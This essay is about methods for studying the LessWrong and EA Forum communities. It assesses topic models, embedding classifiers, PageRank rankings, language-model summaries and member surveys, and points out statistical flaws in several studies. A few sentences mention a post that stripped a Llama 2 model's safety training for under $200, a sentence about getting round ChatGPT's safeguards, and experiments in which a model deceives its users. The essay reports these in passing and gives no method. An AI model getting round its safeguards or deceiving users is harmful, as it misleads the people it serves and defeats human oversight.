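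Researchers can test whether a feature is distinctively religious by looking for it in groups that nobody considers religious. Climate scientists and public-health officials also predict disasters and tell people to change their behaviour, so a warning followed by a call to action isn't enough to show that a community resembles a religion. The anthropologist's comparison of Giving What We Can's pledge to a tithe is closer, because members promise a tenth of their income in a set form of words. But the resemblance would explain more if pledgers who grew up in tithing churches were found to keep their promises more often than other pledgers.

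Transhumanists usually reject the comparison. At the conference, the anthropologist told a discussion group that their search for an ultimate "good" sounded like talk about a deity, and they strongly denied it. Max More calls transhumanism a "nonreligious philosophy of life". In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom gives the movement secular ancestors, including Benjamin Franklin, who wished for a way to embalm drowned people and revive them later, and the French philosopher Condorcet, who thought medicine might lengthen human life without fixed limit. Condorcet still expected people to die, so his hope differs from a promise of eternal life.

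Having secular intellectual ancestors doesn't rule out religious influence, since people can inherit ideas from both traditions. A stronger reply for the communities is that a prediction can resemble a religious one and still be right. People told stories about great floods long before anyone could forecast one, and those stories are no reason to ignore a flood forecast.

The comparison with religion is easiest to test when predictions fail. The American preacher William Miller led his followers to expect the world to end in 1844. When it didn't, the movement split, and some followers reinterpreted the prophecy. Researchers could collect AI forecasts from LessWrong that gave a deadline, and record what the forecasters wrote after it passed. Those who had been wrong might lower their confidence, explain the failure away or stop mentioning it. The researchers would also need to follow forecasters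 whose predictions came true, and compare both groups with economists or engineers who made predictions over the same period.

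## Measuring themes and networks in large collections

Close reading can show that people on a forum talk about AI in a certain way, but not how many of them do or when they started. To find that out, researchers have to classify hundreds or thousands of posts, and they usually have a computer do most of the classifying. They then need to check that the computer classifies posts as a careful reader would.

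### LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study that David Harket posted on LessWrong, is a good example to follow because it describes nearly every step. Harket and his co-authors wanted to know whether the forum's discussion of AI risk changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. They downloaded 901 posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. After cleaning the text and removing posts that weren't in English, they classified 884.

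The group first read around the forum and kept a journal. To choose posts for closer study, they ran a topic model, a program that sorts texts with similar content into topics and lists the most typical words for each. It found 108 topics. They picked two whose activity seemed to change around the releases, and read the ten most upvoted posts and ten most upvoted comments.

The researchers would have mislabelled two topics if they had relied on the word lists alone. They first expected the list "agi, think, like, don't" to come from posts about machines that think, but the writers were giving opinions, as in "I don't think". The other list included "actor", which the researchers first took to mean AI systems acting for themselves, but most writers meant "bad actors", people who use AI to do harm.

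The group drew two categories from this reading. Abstract risk comes from a future AI itself, as in the thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and writers argue for it philosophically. Tangible risk comes from people misusing AI that already exists, and writers support it with demonstrations. The group then searched for terms such as "paperclip-maximizer" and "terrorist", chose three posts of each kind and coded them closely. For one tangible post, the writers had undone the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200. One abstract post was an argument that almost any plan for achieving something superhumanly ambitious would kill everyone.

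Six posts are enough to define two ways of writing about risk and show that both exist, but not to show that there are only two. If a third kind made up a tenth of the forum, even six posts drawn at random would miss it more than half the time, and the group instead searched for clear examples of categories it already had in mind. A post about humans gradually losing power to AI fits neither category well, because it involves neither misuse nor an attack by a superintelligence. An experiment in which an existing model deceives its users fits both, since the danger comes from the AI but the evidence is a demonstration. A researcher could classify 50 random posts, allowing the answers "both" and "neither", and count how often those answers came up.

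### Turning a post into a score

To classify all 884 posts, the group wrote 32 example sentences for each category. An abstract example was "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips", while a tangible one was about getting round ChatGPT's safeguards to make it produce harmful content. A small language model turned each example sentence and post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The group compared the embeddings to measure how closely a post matched each example, with 1 as a perfect match. It split long posts into pieces and averaged the pieces' scores.

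A post's score for a category was 0.7 times its best match with any of the 32 sentences, plus 0.3 times its average match with all of them. The post went into the category with the higher score. Here is an invented post:

| Category | Best match | Average match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 + 0.09 = 0.51 |
| Tangible | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 + 0.12 = 0.47 |

The method narrowly classifies this post as abstract. If the group had weighted the best match and the average equally, both scores would be 0.45. If the average had counted for more than the best match, the post would be classified as tangible. The group reasonably chose weights that favour the strongest single signal, but readers would have more reason to trust the results if they could also see them under other weights.

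Because many posts mix the two kinds of risk, the group also calculated a "tangible lean", the tangible score minus the abstract one. For the invented post this is -0.04, a near tie. In its most cautious analysis, the group also dropped posts with low "confidence", which it defined as the winning score rather than the gap between the two scores. The invented post has a confidence of 0.51, so it easily passes the group's threshold of 0.35. A post that scored 0.30 for abstract and 0.10 for tangible would fail, although it is a much clearer case.

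### Checking the classifier against people

Three members of the group independently coded a random sample of 40 posts, stratified to cover different parts of the collection, and then discussed them to agree on a final answer for each. Before the discussion, pairs of coders agreed 80.1% of the time on average. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.615. The classifier matched the final answers for 34 of the 40 posts (85%).

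The group points out that 85% is higher than the coders' 80% agreement with one another. This isn't a fair comparison, because the first figure measures the classifier's agreement with the final answers, while the second measures the coders' agreement with each other. With two categories, 80% agreement means the three coders were unanimous on about 28 posts and split two to one on about 12. If the discussion then followed the majority, the average coder matched the final answer about 90% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier did.

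Forty posts are also too few to measure accuracy precisely, and the classifier's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%. The group's conclusion that low confidence scores are a useful sign of an ambiguous post is based on only three of the six errors, which had scores below 0.25.

### What changed, and for whom

By the simplest count, tangible posts rose from 28.5% of the total in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after, so about three posts in five were still abstract. In the cautious analysis, which kept 55% of the posts, the average lean moved 0.044 towards tangible. The group reports this change as a Cohen's d of 0.41, meaning that the two years' averages were 0.41 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from the later year would lean more towards tangible risk than one from the earlier year about 61% of the time. The group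 calls the effect "medium-to-large", but 0.41 falls between small (0.2) and medium (0.5) on Cohen's usual scale.

The effect after GPT-4 was smaller (d = 0.29) and no longer statistically significant when the group kept only posts with a confidence of at least 0.45. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. The group's monthly chart also appears to show the first rise starting before ChatGPT's release. The group attributes this to monthly averaging, which weekly averages could confirm.

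A more serious problem is that at least one of the tangible example sentences names ChatGPT, which nobody could have mentioned before its release. A 2023 post about a future AI takeover that mentioned ChatGPT in passing would probably score as more tangible than the same argument written in 2021. Part of the measured shift may therefore be a change in vocabulary. The group could test this by replacing every product name with "an AI system" in the posts and the example sentences, then rerunning the classifier. The group also built its categories from topics it chose because they seemed to shift around the releases, which made a shift between the categories more likely to appear. Some shift is still plausible, because many more people could experiment with a chatbot once there was a free one.

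The group also concluded that most authors write about both kinds of risk, so the forum hadn't split into camps. At the loosest threshold, 94% of authors had written at least one post of each kind. This is hard to reconcile with a collection of 901 posts by 454 authors. If 94% of them had written at least two posts, only about 20 of the 901 could be anyone's third or later post. On forums, a few people usually write a great deal and many write once, so the 94% figure probably leaves out many occasional authors. Among the posts with the highest confidence, the share fell to 2.3%, but so few posts per author remained that hardly anyone could have written both kinds.

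A better test would measure how much authors with at least five posts specialise, both in the real data and in a copy with the labels shuffled at random. If they specialised much more in the real data, that would be evidence of camps. Following the same authors from year to year would also show whether they changed their subject or newcomers introduced the new one.

### Using a topic model to choose what to read

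*From Paperclips to Bombs* used a topic model to help with reading and a classifier to count. In *Cyborg Imaginaries*, Frascaria, Jaramillo-Dent and Latzer (2025) used a topic model to guide their reading and didn't try to measure how common each view was. They studied what people in three Reddit communities expect from human augmentation, including brain-computer interfaces and microchip implants. They searched for terms such as "cybernetic enhancement" and collected 3,914 posts and 194,089 comments, too many to read closely.

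Their model found 101 topics, about a quarter of them off-topic, such as moderation notices and general news. They then drew a network with stronger links between topics that came up together more often in the same discussion. The network helped them pick discussions to read and code by hand. They ended up with two scales. One runs from seeing augmentation as inevitable to seeing it as something people can choose or limit. The other runs from apocalyptic fears of surveillance and dehumanisation to hopes of longer life and freedom from biological limits.

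The scales are useful because they separate two opinions that readers of transhumanist writing easily confuse. Someone can think brain implants are inevitable and still dread them. The researchers call the scales "orthogonal", meaning that a person's place on one doesn't predict their place on the other. To show that, they would need to rate a few hundred random comments on both scales and check for a correlation. People who look forward to augmentation may also be more likely to think it is inevitable. The researchers' network also favours topics that come up alongside many others, so a reader who relies on it could miss a small group that keeps to one subject.

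Researchers in other fields have worked out ways to check whether a topic is a real theme. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, three reviewers separately read up to 30 posts from each topic before naming it, and they set aside a cluster of 91 posts that had no common theme. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reviewed 20 news articles from each topic and kept the topic if at least five were about AI risk. This rule is lenient, since up to three quarters of the reviewed articles could be about something else. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) repeated part of its analysis with embeddings from a model trained on cryptocurrency posts, in case the general-purpose model had missed distinctions that insiders make. Someone studying LessWrong could do the same with a model trained on the forum's own text.

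### Ranking the authors on the EA Forum

Networks can also link people. Matt Brooks and two colleagues collected all the posts and comments on the EA Forum from the start of 2024 until their project in 2025. Brooks ranked the authors with PageRank, a method Google developed for ranking web pages, by treating each comment as a link from the commenter to the post's author.

In the standard version of PageRank, everyone starts with the same score and passes most of it along their links. Someone who leaves eight comments on Ann's posts and two on Ben's passes four times as much to Ann as to Ben. The calculation repeats until the scores settle, so a comment from someone who attracts many comments adds more to the recipient's score than one from someone who attracts none. A person who comments only once all year passes the full amount to one author, while a prolific commenter with the same score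 divides that amount across many comments.

The top author was Toby Tremlett, whose job at the Centre for Effective Altruism is to make the forum a good place for discussion. The prolific commenter Vasco Grilo scored 8.9 times as high as Open Philanthropy, and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog scored 6.2 times as high. Open Philanthropy is one of the movement's main funders but ranked 37th, so the ranking clearly doesn't measure influence over what effective altruists do.

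The ranking measures who attracts discussion, but a comment counts the same whether it praises a post or attacks it. Every link goes to the author of the post, so two people arguing with each other under one of Tremlett's posts both raise his score. Researchers could check how much this affects the ranking by linking each comment to the person it answers and leaving out open threads and announcements.

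Keyword counts have a similar problem. Brooks found that in July 2025 "nematode" was a more popular keyword on the forum than "existential risk", and suggested that people concerned about animal suffering were becoming more vocal. But Grilo, who had written 1,134 comments in the period, is known for writing about the welfare of soil nematodes. Counting how many people used each word would show whether a movement's interests had changed or a few members had posted a lot.

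Brooks also used embeddings to find "twins", pairs of people whose comments were most alike. A language model described Grilo and another user as showing "intellectual alignment". The other user replied that the two disagreed about far too much for that. They had similar embeddings because they argued about the same subjects, often with each other. Using embeddings to find factions is likely to lead to the same mistake.

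### The distance between AI safety and AI ethics

The largest network study closely related to these communities measures the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They called a paper "pure" if all its keywords came from one list and "mixed" otherwise, and labelled each author by tallying their papers.

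They report that over 80% of collaborations (83.1%) take place within one field or the other, but this figure seems to leave out a large part of the network. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. These percentages imply that for each collaboration across the divide, there were about 2.8 between two safety authors and 2.1 between two ethics authors. That makes 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1%, a calculation that includes no collaborations involving mixed authors, who made up 51% of the authors in the network.

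So the figure means two single-field authors who write together are usually from the same field. This is still good evidence of a divide, since only about half of such pairs would match if they formed at random. But it doesn't show that four out of five collaborations in the whole network are within one field.

The labels are rough. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords wrongly labelled 41% of the non-safety papers as safety and 56% of the non-ethics papers as ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but Roytburg and Miller still used the keywords to sort papers into safety and ethics. Their safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily make an ethics paper look mixed.

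They also argue that the two fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, rather than from the divide between the fields. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the top 5%'s share of the paths by 37 points in the real network and by 39 in the shuffled one, which gives little support to their claim that the links are exceptionally fragile.

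Their evidence on distance is also weaker than it first appears. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels made no difference. However, such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so part of the apparent gap may come from ethics being a loosely connected field. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data, so someone could repeat the analysis with the mixed authors included.

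Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers from the two fields. They found that the fields' embeddings had become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics papers. The fields could still be socially divided, since people can study the same problem without working together. Similar texts also don't show agreement, as with Brooks's twins. Both fields now study large language models, which would make their abstracts more alike even if they drew opposite conclusions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

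Both studies cover a different population from the one on LessWrong. They leave out blog posts, and many researchers who write conference papers on adversarial attacks may never have read the forum. A researcher could match people who post on the Alignment Forum to the conference papers and see whether these people are further from ethics researchers than other safety researchers are.

### Asking a language model to read the forum

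Language models can now process far more text than a human researcher can read, and they produce prose that sounds like an expert's. Brooks gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a million tokens (words or parts of words) of EA Forum writing that he considered high-quality and asked for a report on the forum's "egregore", an occult term for a spirit that arises from the thoughts of a group.

The report was full of religious comparisons. One heading was "The AI Singularity as Imminent Eschatology". The report compared disagreements over when advanced AI will arrive to debates about the date of the rapture, and AI developers to a priesthood. It called the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, a fall from grace. A commenter thought it read like the work of a critic of effective altruism, and suspected that the cause was either the word "egregore" or criticism in the model's training data. Brooks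 agreed that the word was close to religion, but said he thought effective altruism was too.

Some readers found the report accurate. One wrote that it had captured every frustration they had felt in almost ten years in and out of the movement. Such reactions are a reason to investigate the report's claims, but they don't show that the claims are true, since people also recognise themselves in horoscopes. The report also can't independently support scholars who compare these communities to religions, because Gemini may have been trained on their comparisons.

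The prompt could have shaped the answer in at least two ways. The word "egregore" invites occult imagery, and asking for a group's hidden spirit assumes that it has one. Gemini described the forum's "unconscious drivers", which nobody can observe in a post. If Brooks had asked for the ten most discussed subjects and the number of posts on each, the report would have been less interesting, but anyone could have checked it.

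The monthly summaries in the same project show a milder version of the problem. Brooks wanted the "vibe" of each month, and the model described February, March and April 2025 each as "a month of whiplash". The forum may have had three such months in a row, but a model prone to the phrase would produce the same summaries. The April summary also seems to conflict with the egregore report's claim that posts calling for direct political action get less engagement than critiques of population ethics, since it mentions a post about the US presidential election that received "massive engagement". Counting the comments on a few hundred posts of each kind would test that claim better than a single example.

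Alejandro Botas, who worked with Brooks, gave models the narrower task of grading every fourth EA Forum post since the start of 2024 from 1 to 10 for qualities such as sound reasoning and good evidence. More capable models' grades agreed better with karma, which he took as a sign that the grades tracked real quality to some extent. A commenter suspected that the models were rewarding tone or complex language, which voters may also like. Another pointed out that a news update with job listings had scored highly. Botas accepted that the models partly measure the wrong thing, and said the best check might be to have philosophers grade the same posts.

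In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several models to identify each guest's conclusions, and the premises behind them, in interviews about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers.

They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed over forecasts and causes, while values and definitions mattered more in disputes about AI companions. If the same is true on LessWrong, new evidence could settle more of the forum's arguments than a critic of its values might expect. The main weakness is that speakers often leave their values unsaid, so the models had to supply 42.5% of the value judgements, compared with about 9% of the factual claims. If the models missed some unspoken values,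 the disagreements would look more factual than they are.

### How to check a model's reading

Human coding is the most important check. Two people could code 200 random posts without seeing the model's answers, and compare their answers with each other's and with the model's. They should do this separately for each year and category, because a model that is right 90% of the time overall can still create a false trend if most of its mistakes fall in one year.

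Researchers can test how much of a finding comes from the prompt by changing it. They could give Gemini the same million tokens and ask for the forum's "workplace culture" or its "scientific habits" instead of its egregore, running each prompt ten times. Claims that appeared every time would be more trustworthy than those that changed with the wording. They could also ask for the egregore of a gardening forum. If the model described a priesthood there too, that would suggest the religious language came from the prompt. Asking about the EA Forum's egregore without supplying any posts would show how much the model was repeating from its training.

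The same check works for counts. Suppose a model found tangible risk in 30% of LessWrong posts under one reasonable definition and in 45% under another. That 15-point gap would be larger than the 11-point rise after ChatGPT. The rise could still be real, but only if it appeared under both definitions.

Researchers also need to test the method on posts they didn't use to develop it. If they keep adjusting a prompt until its results agree with the human coders' on 200 posts, the improvement may not carry over to other posts. They should set aside another 200 at the start and test the final prompt on them once. Some of these should be newer than the model's training data, because a model may have memorised a famous post and the responses to it. Botas compared posts from before and after his models' training cutoffs and found that the grades agreed with karma about equally well in both periods,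 which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the scores.

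## When forum writing misrepresents what the movement believes

A researcher who has counted forum posts correctly still has to work out whose opinions the count describes. In *Is EA half AI*, Andreu, a newcomer to the EA Forum, noticed that at least six of the eleven threads on the front page were about AI, which seemed a lot for a movement with at least ten areas of interest. Another member replied that in a 2024 survey, 31% of effective altruists had made AI risk their top priority and 29% had chosen global health and poverty. The count and the survey are compatible because the count describes the front page on a particular day, while the survey describes the people who responded to it.

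### Four things a post can be evidence of

Suppose someone writes on the forum that AI is the world's most important problem. The post is usually good evidence of what its author believes. To learn something about the forum's regular posters, we would need a sample of posts by many authors. To learn what effective altruists in general believe, we would also have to ask people who never post. The movement's organisations can adopt policies that most members would reject, so their plans and spending are better evidence of their policies than forum posts are.

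Members and organisations did differ in their priorities in the movement's early years. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) analyses a questionnaire for effective altruists that has run since the mid-2010s. In 2015 respondents rated global health and poverty clearly above every other cause. Yet by 2016, as Gleiberman notes, the movement's main funder had made AI safety a priority area, and 80,000 Hours put AI and other existential risks at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems. Anyone who inferred the organisations' plans from the members' opinions, or the reverse, would have been wrong.

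Researchers can move from describing a movement's leaders to describing the whole movement without noticing. Gleiberman writes that effective altruism is not mainly about evaluating aid or raising money for the poor, "as movement leaders and core members themselves admit". She quotes people such as MacAskill, who wrote in 2019 that the Centre for Effective Altruism understood the term quite differently from many in the general public. This is good evidence of what the Centre's leaders thought, but her claim is about the whole movement. In 2024, about 70% of survey respondents still rated global health and poverty a top or near-top priority.

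The study that sorted 884 LessWrong posts into abstract and tangible AI risk similarly measured only posts with two particular tags, but drew a conclusion about how the LessWrong community responded to ChatGPT. The researchers took the number of writers, 454, as a sign of broad participation. They also cite an estimate of about 1.7 million visits to the site a month. Even if every reader visited once a day, the site would have more than 50,000 readers, and fewer than one in a hundred of them would have written any of the posts.

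Writers can easily fix both problems by changing the subject of the sentence. The evidence supports saying that leading effective altruists don't see their movement as mainly about aid, and that LessWrong's tagged posts about AI risk changed after ChatGPT was released.

### Many readers, few writers

The EA Forum also has many more readers than regular writers. Sarah reports in *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* that about 13,700 people used it while logged in during the year to September 2023. About half of the traffic came from people who weren't logged in, so the forum's staff estimated that it had 20,000 to 30,000 users in all. A few users, such as Vasco Grilo, comment prolifically.

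An invented example shows how far posts can differ from readers' opinions. A forum has 10,000 readers, of whom 500 post. Of those who post, 300 hold a certain belief and write six posts each, and the other 200 don't hold it and write two each. Among the 9,500 silent readers, 20% hold the belief. If every post expresses its author's view, the results are as follows:

| What the researcher counts | With the belief | Total | Share |
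|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,800 | 2,200 | 82% |
| People who post | 300 | 500 | 60% |
| All readers | 2,200 | 10,000 | 22% |

Only 22% of people hold a belief that 82% of posts express. Collecting more posts wouldn't help, because even a complete download would give 82%. Counting each author once lowers the figure to 60%, which is correct for people who post. The researcher has to reach the silent readers to get closer to 22%.

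A survey would reach some of the silent readers, but people who post are probably more willing to answer it. Suppose half of the posters respond and only 5% of the silent readers do. The survey then has 250 posters, 150 of whom hold the belief, and 475 silent readers, 95 of whom hold it. That is 245 out of 725, or 34%, which is much closer to the truth than 82% but still too high. If the survey asked people whether they post, the researcher could weight each group by its share of the readership. Posters make up 5% of readers and silent readers 95%, so the corrected figure is (0.05 × 60%) + (0.95 × 20%) = 22%.

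A survey of silent readers can correct the picture a forum gives only if those who answer are like those who don't. Forum posts can also fail to show a belief that most silent readers share. If most of them gave to malaria charities but had nothing new to say about it, the forum could still be full of posts about AI.

### Trying out arguments, joking and pleasing readers

Even an author's own post can be a poor guide to what the author thinks, because members often publish ideas they are unsure of. Many of them say so. One LessWrong commenter described a comment at the start as "just speculation, from a not very concrete memory". In February 2025 the EA Forum held a "draft amnesty", an event that encourages members to publish unfinished work, and a large number of new ideas followed. A researcher who saw so many novel opinions that month might conclude that members were changing their minds,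 when they were only posting old drafts. Anyone who quotes a post with a warning that it is tentative should quote the warning too, and a classifier that splits posts into pieces should keep the warning attached to each piece.

Jokes appear even in official rules. An earlier LessWrong policy on AI writing included a mock conversation in which an AI insists that its text always meets the site's quality standards, then turns out to be "a human pretending to be an LLM pretending to be a human", and so on. Regular readers would get the joke, but a program that extracts claims about AI writing from official pages might record the AI's boast as the site's policy.

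People joke in surveys as well. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, one respondent described their politics as "specifically me-led monarchist". Another guessed that the Tokyo area had 25 billion interconnected rail stations, which raised the mean guess from 729 to about 103 million. The median stayed at 200, so the answer would hardly have affected results reported as medians.

Writers also adapt to their readers, as core members did when they advised one another to talk about malaria in public and AI in private. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in surveys. The LessWrong survey asked people to name a user they appreciated, and one respondent named the survey's organiser, who would be reading the answers. The praise may have been sincere, but it isn't evidence that the organiser is popular.

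### Private decisions and old opinions

Organisations usually make their decisions in meetings, private documents and chats, and forum members hear about them later. According to one of Matt Brooks's monthly summaries of the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours and other major institutions moved decisively towards advanced AI in March 2025. Members then debated the change and complained about transparency. Someone who studied the debate would learn how members reacted to the change, but not why the organisations made it. Job adverts and budgets from the months before would be more useful for finding the reasons, and talking to a former employee who had been in the meetings would be better still.

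Surveys of leaders give only limited evidence of what they think. For its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worked with the Centre and 80,000 Hours to question 25 people who attended a meeting on the movement's direction. The researchers also sent a shorter version to other organisations but got only seven replies, so they sensibly concentrated on the 25. Those answers still give only the views of people at one meeting.

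If nobody mentions a plan on the forum, the organisation may have no plan or may have discussed it elsewhere. The silence therefore doesn't support either a critic's claim of secrecy or a defender's claim that there was nothing to find.

Old posts cause a different error, because they stay online after their authors change their minds. In October 2023, the *Observer* columnist Kenan Malik wrote that MacAskill encourages students to become bankers or traders instead of aid workers or doctors. A member replied on the EA Forum that this advice came from MacAskill's 2013 paper, and that he and the movement's organisations had begun moving away from it by 2015. If so, Malik presented a view as current when it was about eight years out of date.

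Effective altruists often change which cause they put first. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining the movement, and 57% of those, about a quarter of all respondents, had moved away from global poverty. Anything they wrote in favour of poverty charities before the change may still appear in a search, with nothing to show that they now think differently.

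Researchers can guard against this by dating every quotation in the text and checking what the author has written since. "MacAskill argues" needs a recent source, so a researcher citing a 2013 source can write "In 2013 MacAskill argued" instead. An old post is still good evidence of what its author thought at the time, so Gleiberman could use posts from 2011 to show what some members were planning that year.

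### Text written with AI

Researchers can no longer assume that the person named on a post chose its words. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 237 people answered a question about their use of language models. Of these, 77 said they generated new writing with a model and then edited it, and 91 said they had a model edit their own writing. The question covered all their writing, so the answers don't show how much of LessWrong was AI-written.

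Rules that LessWrong introduced in 2026 require authors to put AI-written text in a marked block that names the model. The rules cover text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. They don't cover light editing by a model, or a model's arguments and examples if the author puts them in their own words. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI detector, including those by established users.

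LessWrong's staff want posts to be testimony. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim shouldn't have to admit that a language model wrote the sentence and that they aren't very confident. The staff also warn that models add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning. A researcher who counts words such as "probably" to measure how sure members are could therefore be counting words that a model added.

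Posts from before the change are harder to judge. LessWrong's previous rule allowed AI help if the author spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. The staff admit that this was close to a ban and that they enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones. AI-written text from that period is therefore more likely to have survived in posts by established users, which a researcher would normally trust most.

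Members also disagreed about what the new rules meant. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. He thought he would have had to label several of his most popular posts. The staff told him he wouldn't, because they hadn't had transcription in mind and none of the posts he listed had triggered the detector. So a post with no label and a detector score of zero may still contain prose written by a model.

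The EA Forum instead labels whole posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. At the thresholds its moderators chose, they expect the detector to miss some posts with a small amount of AI text. Tremlett and Francis (2026) explain in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that the forum scans posts but doesn't label comments or "quick takes" (short, informal posts), although it asks authors to disclose AI use in them. A researcher who removes every labelled post will still have an unknown amount of AI text, especially in the comments.

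Removing labelled posts can also remove sincere opinions. The forum's moderators accept that a non-native English speaker may have a model redraft a post, and the author may agree with every word of the result. Running an analysis with and without labelled posts would show whether they change the conclusion. Labels also don't show where an idea came from. One commenter objected that people can follow a model's mistaken reasoning and write it up entirely in their own words. Another replied that they cared about knowing whose voice they were hearing. Both have a point, but a researcher who wants to know whether AI is changing members' opinions needs to ask the members how they formed those opinions.

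### What the surveys found

About 1,850 people answered the questions about causes in the 2024 EA Survey. Pedersen and Moss report that 35% rated AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, slightly more than the figures Andreu was given. Animal welfare followed with 21%, then biosecurity with 15% and mental health with 5%. These figures add up to 106%, so some people must have named more than one top priority, and the 35% can't be read as the share of effective altruists who put AI above everything else.

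Andreu made a related mistake, concluding that a forum half about AI reasonably matched a movement in which a third of people worried about it. The other member pointed out that the third included only people who had made AI their top cause. Pedersen and Moss found that about 70% of respondents rated it a top or near-top priority, the same as for global health and poverty. And with only eleven threads in the sample, the share of AI threads over a longer period could easily have been a third or two thirds.

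The survey partly supports Gleiberman's distinction between public-facing and core effective altruism. Highly engaged respondents wanted to give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents wanted to give them 29.7% and 45.8% respectively. More engaged members favour longtermist causes, as she would expect, but even they would give most of the resources to other causes. Her argument is mainly about leaders, though, whereas the survey counted anyone who described their own engagement as high or considerable as "highly engaged".

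Averages can also hide disagreements. Respondents were neutral on average about whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, but only because many agreed and many disagreed. Climate change and mental health both had low average ratings, but in Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, 67% of respondents gave mental health a middling rating, while over a third put climate change near the top and about as many wanted little or nothing spent on it. A critic who wrote that effective altruists don't care about climate change would be wrong about a large minority of them.

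Members misjudge their own movement too. In the surveys behind *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company AE Studio asked effective altruists what they thought of longtermism and what they expected the community to think. They expected the community to favour it, but their own answers were fairly evenly spread and leaned slightly against it. Reading the forum may have given them the wrong impression, though the survey didn't test this. The sample may also have been unusual. The two surveys had about 375 participants between them, and one reader who started the questionnaire complained that it was much longer than advertised. But the EA Survey found a similar split with a much larger sample, which makes AE Studio's result more believable.

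The LessWrong survey had 558 respondents in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The median respondent in 2024 was 31. That year, 92% of respondents were male at birth, 78% were white and not Hispanic, and 49% lived in the United States. More called themselves liberal (36%) than libertarian (28%). Only 26% considered themselves effective altruists, although another 31% chose "sorta", which fits the partial overlap in the 2016 survey.

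Readers of LessWrong's AI posts may be surprised that 47% of survey respondents did not consider themselves part of the AI alignment community at all. The survey's organiser skips most of the AI posts. The median respondent put the probability of a global catastrophe at 30%, but a quarter said 10% or less and another quarter said more than 65%. At a meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk in February 2026, the median estimate was 25%. The two medians are not directly comparable, because the question at the meeting was about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the result covers only the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

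### Who answers the surveys

People choose whether to take the EA Survey, and its results imply that somewhat more than half of those who did were highly engaged. The overall average for longtermist causes was about 35%, a little closer to the highly engaged group's 38.9% than to the other group's 29.7%. If only one in five effective altruists is highly engaged, the average for the whole movement would be about 32% for longtermist causes and 43% for near-term causes that help people. Nobody knows the true proportion, but researchers could show how the results change under several guesses.

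The number of respondents to the LessWrong survey fell from 558 in 2023 to 279 in 2024, which shows how much depends on who hears about a survey. The organiser attributed the drop to a busy December and less effort spent on publicity. The number of people who had taken an earlier survey fell only from 166 to 140, while the number who said they hadn't fell from 349 to 119, so repeat respondents went from under a third of the sample to about half. The median age rose by two years between the surveys, but this may only mean that fewer newcomers answered.

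The respondents also wrote far more than ordinary readers do. In 2024, 27% had written a post that moderators put on the front page, and the organiser refused to believe this was true of users in general. Only a third had never posted or commented. People also skip questions selectively. The average reported IQ was 137, but only 66 of the 279 respondents gave one, and people with high scores are probably more willing to share them.

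Even a large survey of a blog's readers can misrepresent the movement. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew on 5,975 people, partly because the blog emails all its subscribers about the survey. They represent the blog's readers much better than a sample of 279 people represents LessWrong's, but many of the blog's readers don't consider themselves rationalists.

Surveys of current members also miss the people who have left. In 2025 a long-time member wrote on the EA Forum that their heart was no longer in effective altruism, partly because the topic of advanced AI had taken over the movement. If many such people stop answering surveys, the average interest in AI among respondents will rise even if nobody changes their mind. Farewell posts on the forum can reveal this, and researchers could measure it by surveying the same people over several years.

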